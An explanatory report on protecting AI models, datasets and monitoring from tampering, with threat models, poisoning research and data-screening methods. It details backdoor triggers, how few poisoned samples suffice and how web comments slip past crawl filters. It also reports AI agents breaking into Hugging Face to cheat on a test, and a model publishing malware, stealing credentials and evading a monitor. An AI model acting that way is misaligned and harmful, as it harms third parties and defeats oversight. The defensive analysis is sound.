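# Protecting AI models, datasets and pipelines from tampering while keeping monitoring private

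## What tampering and private monitoring mean

Tampering with an AI system means deliberately changing it without permission. The attacker may alter the data the system learned from, the code that trained it, the finished model, or the records its operators use to monitor it. A system has integrity if nobody has secretly changed it. Work on AI integrity draws on ordinary computer security, which has long had ways to show that a file is the one its maker released. It also draws on machine-learning research, because an AI model learns much of its behavior from examples, and an attacker could have written some of them.

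Operators monitor a model in use by checking its inputs and outputs for signs of faults, misuse and attacks. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, so monitoring that protects the system can also expose its users. An operator who obscures or deletes that text to protect users may also lose evidence of an attack.

The running example is an invented company that downloads a language model (a program that produces text) with 70 billion parameters. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 200,000 past customer support records. It then serves 1,000,000 conversations a day, one per user.

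### From collected data to a running model

A pipeline is the chain of steps, software and machines that turns collected data into a running model. The first step is collecting data, mostly from the public web, which leaves text files, a list of their sources, and the code used to filter them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that some publishers distribute a dataset only as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the content of the pages, which changes the data without changing the list.

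In pre-training, the next stage, the model learns general patterns of language by repeatedly predicting the next token, or fragment of text, across an enormous collection. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far too many for anyone to read through. This stage leaves training code, settings, copies of the weights saved partway and the final weights. The support company did none of this work and sees only the result. This is normal for generative AI, where one organisation often collects the data and trains the model while another builds the product.

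Fine-tuning uses far less data, and people choose it more carefully. The recipe for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, shows how many parts the process can have. People wrote model answers for the system to imitate. Other people compared pairs of outputs, and developers used those comparisons to train a second model to score answers. They then adjusted the main model to earn high scores. Someone who altered the comparisons would change what the assistant is rewarded for without modifying the assistant directly. The support company's process is simpler and involves 200,000 records, a training script and a new set of weights.

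Those weights then sit in storage. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. Staff copy the files, compress them and move them between machines, and anyone with write access to a copy can replace it with a different model.

To serve a model, the operator loads its weights into memory and runs them with other software. The operator adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that goes before each user's message. The software may also fetch documents for the model to draw on, or act on its answers, for instance by issuing a refund. Changing one sentence of the system prompt can change every later conversation without any training. Attackers can also alter the loaded weights. The security firm Eclypsium changed a chatbot's answers by altering weights in the memory of a running machine, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked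 so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack requires network access to particular management hardware, and some protections must be disabled. Nvidia, whose platform the firm used, replied that strong memory protections block the attack.

A live system also produces logs, which become training data if the company fine-tunes next month's model on this month's conversations. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies, therefore applies the same security standard to user feedback as to the original training data.

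### Integrity beside confidentiality and availability

Security specialists usually set integrity beside two other properties. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply all of them to AI:

- **Confidentiality** is the secrecy of weights, training data, and users' inputs and outputs. A thief who copies the weights breaks it.
- **Integrity** is freedom from secret or unauthorised changes, in the weights, the data and the machinery of training and serving. Someone who plants hidden behaviour in a leading model breaks it.
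- **Availability** means that the system works when people need it. An attacker who floods a data centre with requests until it stops responding breaks it.

An intruder can break one of these properties without breaking the others. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for anyone to download, reported a recent example in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026). An autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's production infrastructure and breached confidentiality by reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, so their integrity appears to have held.

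The qualification matters because stolen credentials can later let someone make changes, and a search for tampering is only as reliable as the record of the files' earlier state. The entry point also matters. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* that the attack began in the data-processing pipeline with a malicious dataset.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost money, so companies prevent them, and the research organisation RAND has published a defensive framework against theft of weights. They see no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, sets security levels and gives concrete guidance. This claim looks a little too strong, since the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues maps the attacks and the NSA guidance is fairly concrete about data, but agreed security levels do seem to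 be missing.

### Hashes and signatures

The basic tool for detecting a changed file is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of its contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any input, from one word to 140 gigabytes, into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so if the hash of the support company's downloaded model matches the one the publisher lists, the company can be confident that it has the same file. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same check for datasets built from web addresses, where it would expose the trick with the purchased domains.

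An attacker who can replace a file on the publisher's website can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the file and that it is unchanged.

Suppose the company's data manager signs the 200,000 support records on Monday, and on Tuesday an intruder edits a phone number in one of them. The signature check before Wednesday's training run fails, because the intruder could not sign the altered records without the manager's key. The NSA guidance applies signatures to a dataset's whole history. The original is signed, whoever revises the data signs the revision, and an append-only ledger records the sequence, so no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed.

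Files also need protection while a machine is working on them. A trusted execution environment is an area protected by the processor, and its contents should stay hidden even from the machine's operator.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Hashes and signatures can show that a file has not changed since somebody vouched for it, but not whether the file was sound at that point. If the dataset already contained bad records when the data manager signed it on Monday, the signature covers those records too.

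Poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Suppose a contractor adds fifty records to the 200,000, equal to 0.025 per cent of them, and in each one the support agent answers a billing question with a fraudster's phone number. If the attack works, the fine-tuned model gives out that number too. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover both this "data poisoning" and "model poisoning", in which an attacker modifies the model itself.

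A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. BadNets, from 2017, was the first published attack to create a backdoor by poisoning training data. The attack added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and relabelled them as a class the attacker chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then misclassified any image carrying the patch.

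At the support company, the contractor's fifty records might instead show customers quoting the order code "kx7q2m9d" and agents immediately approving a refund. No ordinary customer would type that code, so it could serve as the trigger for a backdoor. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the data or, with access to the weights, without touching the data at all. Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger, as in the example of the fraudster's phone number.

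The same fraud is easier to spot in ordinary software. If a line in the refund program sends any refund above $100 to a manager, and someone changes 100 to 10,000, a reviewer who compares the old and new versions can see the altered line and read what it does. Fine-tuning changes weights by design, often billions of them, and no single weight holds the refund rule. Comparing the model before and after reveals an enormous number of differences, nearly all of which the company wanted.

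Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on AI integrity to be potentially harder to deal with than attacks on software, because a poisoned example becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. As the NSA guidance puts it, "an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic". According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, analysts can reverse-engineer traditional software to map its behaviour but can do nothing close to that with models, even when the weights are public. This overstates how easy traditional software is to inspect, since serious bugs can survive for years in code that anyone may read, but the gap is still wide.

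A more basic difficulty is that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data, according to research described by Vassilev and colleagues. For example, a model that treats one rare code specially because of a backdoor looks much like a model that has learned a real but rare product code.

Trying inputs until something odd happens is also unlikely to find a trigger. There are about 2.8 trillion possible eight-character codes made of lower-case letters and digits. Testing one code per conversation, at the support company's full rate of a million conversations a day, would take more than 7,000 years. Real testers have better methods than blind guessing, but normal answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that no trigger exists.

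### What monitoring collects and whom it can harm

Checks before launch are not conclusive, so operators keep checking afterward. A monitor is software or a person that examines a live system's inputs, outputs or actions. The support company's log of one conversation might contain the user's messages, the model's answers, the time, the account number, any documents the software fetched and any refund it issued. A monitor uses such logs to produce monitoring results, such as a flag on a conversation, a risk score, a summary or a weekly statistic.

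Users are most clearly at risk. Support logs contain home addresses, card disputes and sometimes explanations of why someone can't pay this month. Monitoring results can be worse for privacy than the raw text, because a flag reading "possible self-harm" beside an account number makes highly sensitive information easy to find. False alarms add to the exposure. If the company's monitor wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations, and staff read everything it flagged, they would read conversations from about 1,000 blameless people a day.

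Monitoring can reveal sensitive information about firms too. Suppose the company answers questions on behalf of a kettle manufacturer. A chart of complaints by topic contains no customer names, but a competitor who saw a sudden rise in "overheating" complaints could learn of a fault before the manufacturer announces a recall.

Besides protecting users' privacy, the operator has its own reason to keep detection rules secret, since an attacker who learns them can evade them. If the monitor flags every refund above $500, for example, an attacker who knows this can ask for $490. The NSA guidance advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If the monitor is itself an AI model, its flags and summaries would therefore get the same protection as the conversations they came from.

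People who run these systems have noticed the problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) surveys the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

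They sort monitoring into six kinds by what it checks: that the system works as intended, that the service stays up, that people can use and understand it, that it withstands attack and misuse, that it complies with the law, and that its wider effects are good. One barrier they list as common to all six is that monitoring may infringe security and privacy.

One workshop participant asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Removing names from the logs is not enough. Rao and colleagues cite work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. In that work, the timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider work out whose agent it was, even though its identifier revealed nothing. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive material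 such as sexually explicit stories.

Privacy can also limit the sharing of what monitoring finds. Activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may prevent sharing too. Yet participants wanted to know more about who uses these systems, for instance whether children do, because that changes what is at stake.

This is evidence of what practitioners worry about. The NIST team sorted remarks and excerpts into themes but did not measure how often monitoring has exposed anyone or how badly, so the "may" in the finding is appropriate.

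The more detail a monitoring result keeps, the more it can reveal about somebody. Rao and colleagues borrow the phrase "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" for this problem. They note that some tools release only aggregated insights into how people use a system. Other tools are meant to run entirely inside the organisation that develops or deploys the system, on the assumption that other privacy safeguards are in place. At the support company, a daily count of refund conversations would identify nobody, but it would hardly change if one person typed the secret order code. Full transcripts would preserve the evidence of that refund, but the company would have to keep a million people's words a day on its disks.

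## Working out who could tamper and where

The support company has too many files, machines and logs to guard them all equally well. To decide where to focus its effort, it needs a threat model, a written account of what somebody could attack, who might do it and what would follow. The company first lists its assets, meaning anything that, if altered, would change the model's behaviour or what staff know about that behaviour. For each asset, it asks what access an attacker would need, how visible a change would be and how many systems would inherit the change.

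| Asset | Access an attacker needs | How visible a change would be | What inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data behind the base model | A web page or code repository that developers collect | Barely visible among trillions of tokens, and the company never sees the data | Every product built on the base model |
| Base weights | Write access to the publisher's account or to the company's copy | Obvious if staff compare hashes, invisible if they don't | Everyone who downloads that copy |
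| The 200,000 support records | A contractor's or employee's write access | Low, because a false record can read like a real one | The fine-tuned model, and later ones trained on the same records |
| Conversations and ratings kept for training | A customer account | Low, among a million conversations a day | Next month's model |
| Data filters | Write access to the filter's code, or to the examples it learned from | Low, because the filter still runs and still rejects things | Every dataset that passes through it |
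| Software packages | The ability to publish a package that staff might install | Moderate: anyone can read the code, but few people do | Every machine that installs it |
| System prompt | Write access to one text file | High for anyone who rereads it | Every conversation from that moment |
| Monitoring stores: logs, flags and detection rules | Administrator access, or a stolen password | Low, since a deleted entry leaves nothing to read | Every later investigation |

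Data filters, the programs that remove bad records before training, are easy to leave off such a list. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker can swap a filter for a less accurate one or interfere with its development, for instance by corrupting the examples that teach it to recognise poison. Suppose the company's filter rejects any record with a phone number that is missing from an approved list. Someone who adds the fraudster's number to that list lets the contractor's fifty records through, while the filter still rejects other bad records. An attacker with only read access can still copy the filter and privately test poisoned records against it until they pass.

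A malicious system prompt could set off a backdoor already in the model by including its trigger, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. If somebody added the refund code "kx7q2m9d" to the system prompt, it would be present in every conversation without any customer typing it.

An attacker who raises the refund alert threshold from $500 to $5,000, deletes a day's flags or breaks the logging software makes other attacks harder to notice. Changing the monitoring stores doesn't affect the model at first, but the logs are also used in next month's training, so an edited log can become poisoned training data.

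Tampering with the base model has by far the widest reach. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 in which a handful of AI coding agents write nearly all new software at the top American technology companies, and Chinese intelligence poisons one of them. The poisoned agent plants subtle bugs in the code of banks, defence contractors and government agencies, and nobody notices for nine months. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, so a compromised model could pass on its hidden behaviour.

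### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. In model sabotage, the attacker wants to make it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or slower and costlier to run. In model subversion, the attacker plants behaviour meant to advance their own interests. Banerjee and Aarne argue that sabotage is fairly easy to notice because it lowers scores on tests that developers already run.

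They grade subversion by its sophistication. Systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, worries them least, because the model shows it consistently and evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. The next grade is a basic backdoor like the refund code. Attackers can already build one, and can make it harder to find by requiring two triggers together. If the backdoor needed both the refund code and the support company's name, the publisher of the base model would be unlikely to set it off in its own tests.

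The highest grade is the sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes on the attacker's behalf in many situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models can't do this but may be able to in the near future. The attacker might use exactly the same poisoning technique as for a backdoor, but the poisoned model would have to be more capable.

Confidence that evaluators will detect bias needs a qualification, because they find it only on topics they think to test. Even if a poisoned support model talked customers out of warranty claims every time, test questions about politics would not reveal it.

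### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. States have money, skill and a record of sabotaging weapons programmes and industrial control systems. But they risk diplomatic damage or retaliation if exposed, and they may not want to use up a rare, undisclosed software flaw on a minor target.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt tampering. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. Executives can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but that limited money and skill would mostly confine them to crude poisoning of public data. The last attacker they consider is a misaligned AI agent, an AI system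 with goals its makers did not intend, which might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They thought current models probably weren't capable enough to do this.

They are writing about the most advanced models, and the support company's position is different. An intelligence service probably has little reason to target a kettle helpline, but it might well poison a base model that the company and thousands of other firms download. An insider needs only permission to add fifty records, which the contractor already has.

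### Poisoned data and altered weights

Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the main route for both sabotage and subversion, and rank direct changes to the weights lower. One reason is that an outsider can try to poison pre-training data just by publishing web pages, without breaking into anything, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough. The outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning fine-tuning data usually takes an insider, but the insider can study the filters first, and developers may check private data less carefully.

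Fine-tuning on users' conversations opens that route to outsiders too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could prompt a model into giving bad answers and reward them with a "thumbs up", gradually shifting its behaviour. The support company would be exposed to this every month.

Banerjee and Aarne's other reason is that weight edits are easier to detect than poisoned data. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves conspicuous zeros, and adding random noise, which causes a jump in prediction errors that developers can see by comparing the model with saved earlier versions. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents poisoned data that a defender cannot filter out even when the defender knows precisely how the attacker made it. Rewriting every example with a different model did not stop the attack.

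But both edits are crude sabotage. Someone who wants to subvert a model can train it further on poisoned examples and save the result, and there is no reason to expect this to cause rows of zeros or a jump in errors. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes a developer doing this over a weekend, producing an open coding model that inserted backdoors into some of the code it wrote. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about a "model swap", in which an attacker replaces a whole model with a poisoned one, so the disagreement is partly about labels. Replaced weights still belong near the top of the support company's list, because it did not train its base model and has none of the publisher's earlier versions for comparison.

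The access needed to swap a model can be ordinary. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who owned the Hugging Face account holding a set of models. The researcher added remote-control malware to one of them and uploaded it again, so anyone who loaded the model would run the malware.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne argue that data poisoning already happens outside the laboratory. As their main evidence, they write that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, "successfully backdoored" the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories.

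The claim that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on a public repository of jailbreaks comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 6 February 2025). Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and Pliny's repository had them for more than 25 models. The evidence is that when a user asked R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and to liberate itself, R1 dropped its restrictions, apparently without any internet connection.

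This is thin evidence. They show one prompt and don't report trying it with an invented name in place of Pliny's, or on a model whose training data predates the repository. They also did not inspect DeepSeek's data. The security firm HiddenLayer found in *DeepSh\*t* that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, so the prompt might have worked without any planted text.

Planted text can also reach a model through its search tool. In a similar stunt, reported in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with instructions seeded on the internet months earlier. The model retrieved them while answering, so they did not have to be in its training data. In R1's case, the repository may well have been in the training data and may have contributed to the behaviour, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

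### Hugging Face, July 2026

There is much better evidence for the break-in at Hugging Face. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had inferred that the site might host the test's datasets and solutions.

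OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared them with other agents. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's machines disclose confidential files. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, agents had run code on 41 of its data-processing machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions, beginning on 9 July, by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report.

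Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. The agents did add material, including the malicious dataset. OpenAI also says that its agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository on the site in May, in an episode it considers unrelated. Adding a repository is different from changing someone else's. Agents looking for test answers had little reason to change a stranger's model, but they held credentials that could write to the platform. The public record therefore supports the conclusion that nobody has found an altered model, but not the stronger conclusion that the agents could not have altered one.

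Both companies have an interest in how the incident looks, but their accounts agree on the main facts. OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and they focused on how the agents collaborated, so their 91-page analysis is not an audit of hosted files. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

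In a threat model, credentials matter more than how new the attacker is. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. The company should therefore list each asset with every password and access key that can change it.

### The malicious PyPI package

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked the software supply chain. During a hacking test against a fictional company, the model read instructions telling the company's staff to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model created a malicious one and published it under that name on the real PyPI.

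PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model's code stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Anthropic did not date the attack and said only that the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed that day was from April 2026.

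Anthropic's later, fuller assessment suggests that the damage was narrower than it first appeared, but that the model's conduct was worse. The company now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors scanning new packages in isolated environments, although one leaked credentials that opened a live database. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It now says that the model was reckless and read the evidence selectively when it decided that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic also tested one type of monitor afterwards and found that it would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning was so persuasive. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company released the transcript, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

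Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned agent that tampers to advance its own goals, but neither incident quite fits that description. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. An agent can evidently break into systems and publish malware merely because doing so helps it complete its assigned task. The support company should therefore treat any agent with access to its systems as a possible attacker, including one its own staff have given a harmless task.

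### Criminals

Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of main attackers. They argue that tampering with a model takes skill and pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. An attacker could bias the models that financial firms use for trading advice and profit from the price movements, but they consider this scheme too unpredictable and too hard to coordinate.

Recent attacks on AI developers support part of this argument. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* reports that in May 2026, malware disguised as an OpenAI project called "Privacy Filter" reached Hugging Face's trending list. A company looking to protect its users' data would have been a likely victim. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports 244,000 users, though that figure may be unreliable, and says that the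 malware collected cryptocurrency wallets, login tokens and private keys. This looks like ordinary theft, with no sign that the thieves wanted to change how anyone's model behaved.

OSV's database entry *Malicious code in anthropy (PyPI)* (2026) describes a package whose name nearly matches that of Anthropic's official software kit. When a program loads the package, it opens a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. The entry does not establish who made the package or why.

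A thief who finds the password to the company's model storage can sell it or use it to replace the weights. The support company's model also issues refunds, so the economics of attacking it are quite different from those of a trading scheme. If twenty people a day typed the secret code and asked for $490 each, just under the alert threshold, they would collect $9,800 a day. The attacker's main expense would be getting fifty false records into a file. Banerjee and Aarne may be right to discount criminals as a threat to the most advanced models, but a company whose model can spend money should put criminals near the top of its list of threats.

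### A ranking for the support company

The ranking below is based on how easily a plausible attacker could get access, how much harm would follow and how long the tampering might go unnoticed. These are rough judgements that depend on the business. For example, a backdoored base model would move up several places if the company started answering questions for a defence ministry, and fraud through the fine-tuning records would move down if the model could no longer issue refunds.

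| Rank | Threat | Likeliest attacker | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff install a malicious package or model that steals their credentials | Criminals, or an AI agent pursuing a task | Several cases came to light in 2026. It takes one employee's mistake and opens the way to most of the threats below. |
| 2 | Someone plants a backdoor or a false phone number in the 200,000 support records | A contractor or employee, perhaps working with fraudsters | It needs only ordinary access, pays directly and is hard to see. |
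| 3 | Someone replaces the stored weights | An insider, or anyone with stolen credentials | The attacker controls everything the model does. A hash check would catch it, if staff run one. |
| 4 | Someone edits the system prompt | An insider, or anyone with stolen credentials | It affects a million conversations a day, but staff can read the change and reverse it quickly. |
| 5 | Someone weakens the data filter, the refund alert or the logs | An insider, or an intruder hiding another attack | It does little harm alone but lets other attacks last longer. |
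| 6 | Customers steer next month's model through conversations and ratings | Fraudsters | They need no break-in, but they can't be sure of the result. |
| 7 | The base model arrives with a backdoor | A state, or an insider at the publisher | The company would struggle to detect it, but such an attacker probably has more valuable targets. |
| 8 | Someone sabotages the model so that it answers badly | A resentful employee | Customers would complain within hours. |
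| 9 | The base model has a secret loyalty | A state, or an executive at the publisher | The harm could be severe, but Banerjee and Aarne consider it beyond current models. |

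## Screening training data for poison

Two threats in the support company's ranking come through training data: false records among the 200,000 it uses for fine-tuning, and poisoned web pages in the data used to train its base model. Screening means examining data before training and removing whatever looks like poison. Before training, the poison is still text that staff can read and delete. Screening has to be more thorough if a small amount of poison can do harm.

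### How few documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If that were right, large models would be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens unnoticed in a dataset of 260 billion. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The models generally used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, though some of the smaller ones used half or double that. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion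 tokens.

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing was noticeably worse.

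The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but learned the backdoor about equally well. The extra clean text did not dilute the poison, so a bigger dataset mainly gives an attacker more places to plant it.

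Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where the support company is exposed. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch into German when it saw a trigger. The attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time once the data contained somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For n examples, of which b are poisoned, they fitted this curve:

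success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

As b grows, the exponent 0.9^b shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 100 per cent. The size of the dataset barely matters, since going from 1,000 examples to the support company's 200,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about six. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results, and they did not test datasets as large as 200,000. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how strongly each example adjusts the model, and it ranged from 20 to 90 in one set of runs. Still, the contractor's fifty records are about as many as this kind of attack has needed.

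The support company's base model has 70 billion parameters, over five times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. The fine-tuning experiments partly address the question about complex behaviour. A trigger made a Meta model answer harmful requests, and the number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their percentage of the data. But nobody in this study planted such behaviour during pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence when they read the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size.

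Later training can weaken a planted backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models further on German questions with English answers, the German backdoor almost disappeared from a model poisoned in pre-training, and its success rate fell below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't write them. Further training on ordinary clean text also weakened the backdoor, but more slowly.

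### From a web comment to the training set

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get them there first, which Anthropic argues was always the main obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in a training set.

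The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real sites. They then ran the edited pages through the processing steps behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
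| The comment survives when software extracts plain text from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying these percentages gives 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 187,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have a comment section, and automated commenting software can do this.

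The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a comment on a good page passes along with it. Pages carrying the planted text passed slightly less often than pages with their original comments, 5.5 per cent against 7.2, but Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. Planting text through advertisements doesn't work. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found no text advertisements, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code.

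The 0.13 per cent figure is probably too favourable to the attacker, because a page can have a comment section without letting strangers post. In a count of comment platforms by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only pages like those, the number to try would rise above 800,000.

The comparison with the 250-document result is also weak, because Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. So 250 comments would contain only about 3 per cent as much poisoned text, and neither team tested whether that is enough.

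Graf and colleagues tested larger amounts. They trained small models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned (about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments), the largest model preferred the favoured brand 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points (53.6 against 51.3 per cent). Strangers can probably get text into a training set through comment sections, but there is little evidence yet that they can control a finished assistant that way.

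### Admitting sources and removing duplicates

Screening takes five steps, in this order: admit sources, remove duplicates, filter what remains, test the filter with known bad samples, and record which model wrote each synthetic example.

Developers can decide which sources to accept data from before examining its content. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of each web page, and giving data from outside suppliers extra scrutiny. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. These measures don't require anyone to recognise poison, so they are especially useful when it looks like ordinary text. The drawback is that removing comments also removes discussions between people, from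 which a model may learn something useful.

The support company can be much stricter and refuse any record that doesn't match a real ticket in its customer database. The contractor would then have to edit real conversations instead of inventing fifty. Signatures can reveal edits made after collection, so screening only has to deal with records that were already bad when they arrived.

Removing duplicates stops an attacker from planting 250 copies of one document. It takes few resources but is easy to evade. In Graf and colleagues' pipeline, it did not affect the planted comments because each was on a different page. It also wouldn't catch the contractor's records if each were worded differently.

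Counting rare strings, a related check, would do better against the refund backdoor. It will expose the code "kx7q2m9d" if fifty conversations contain it and it appears nowhere else in the company's systems. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that comparing word frequencies caught every poisoned example in an older attack built around the made-up word "BadMagick", though their own attack defeats this method.

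### What a filter's accuracy buys

Suppose a developer has one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. The filter removes about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Two or three poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

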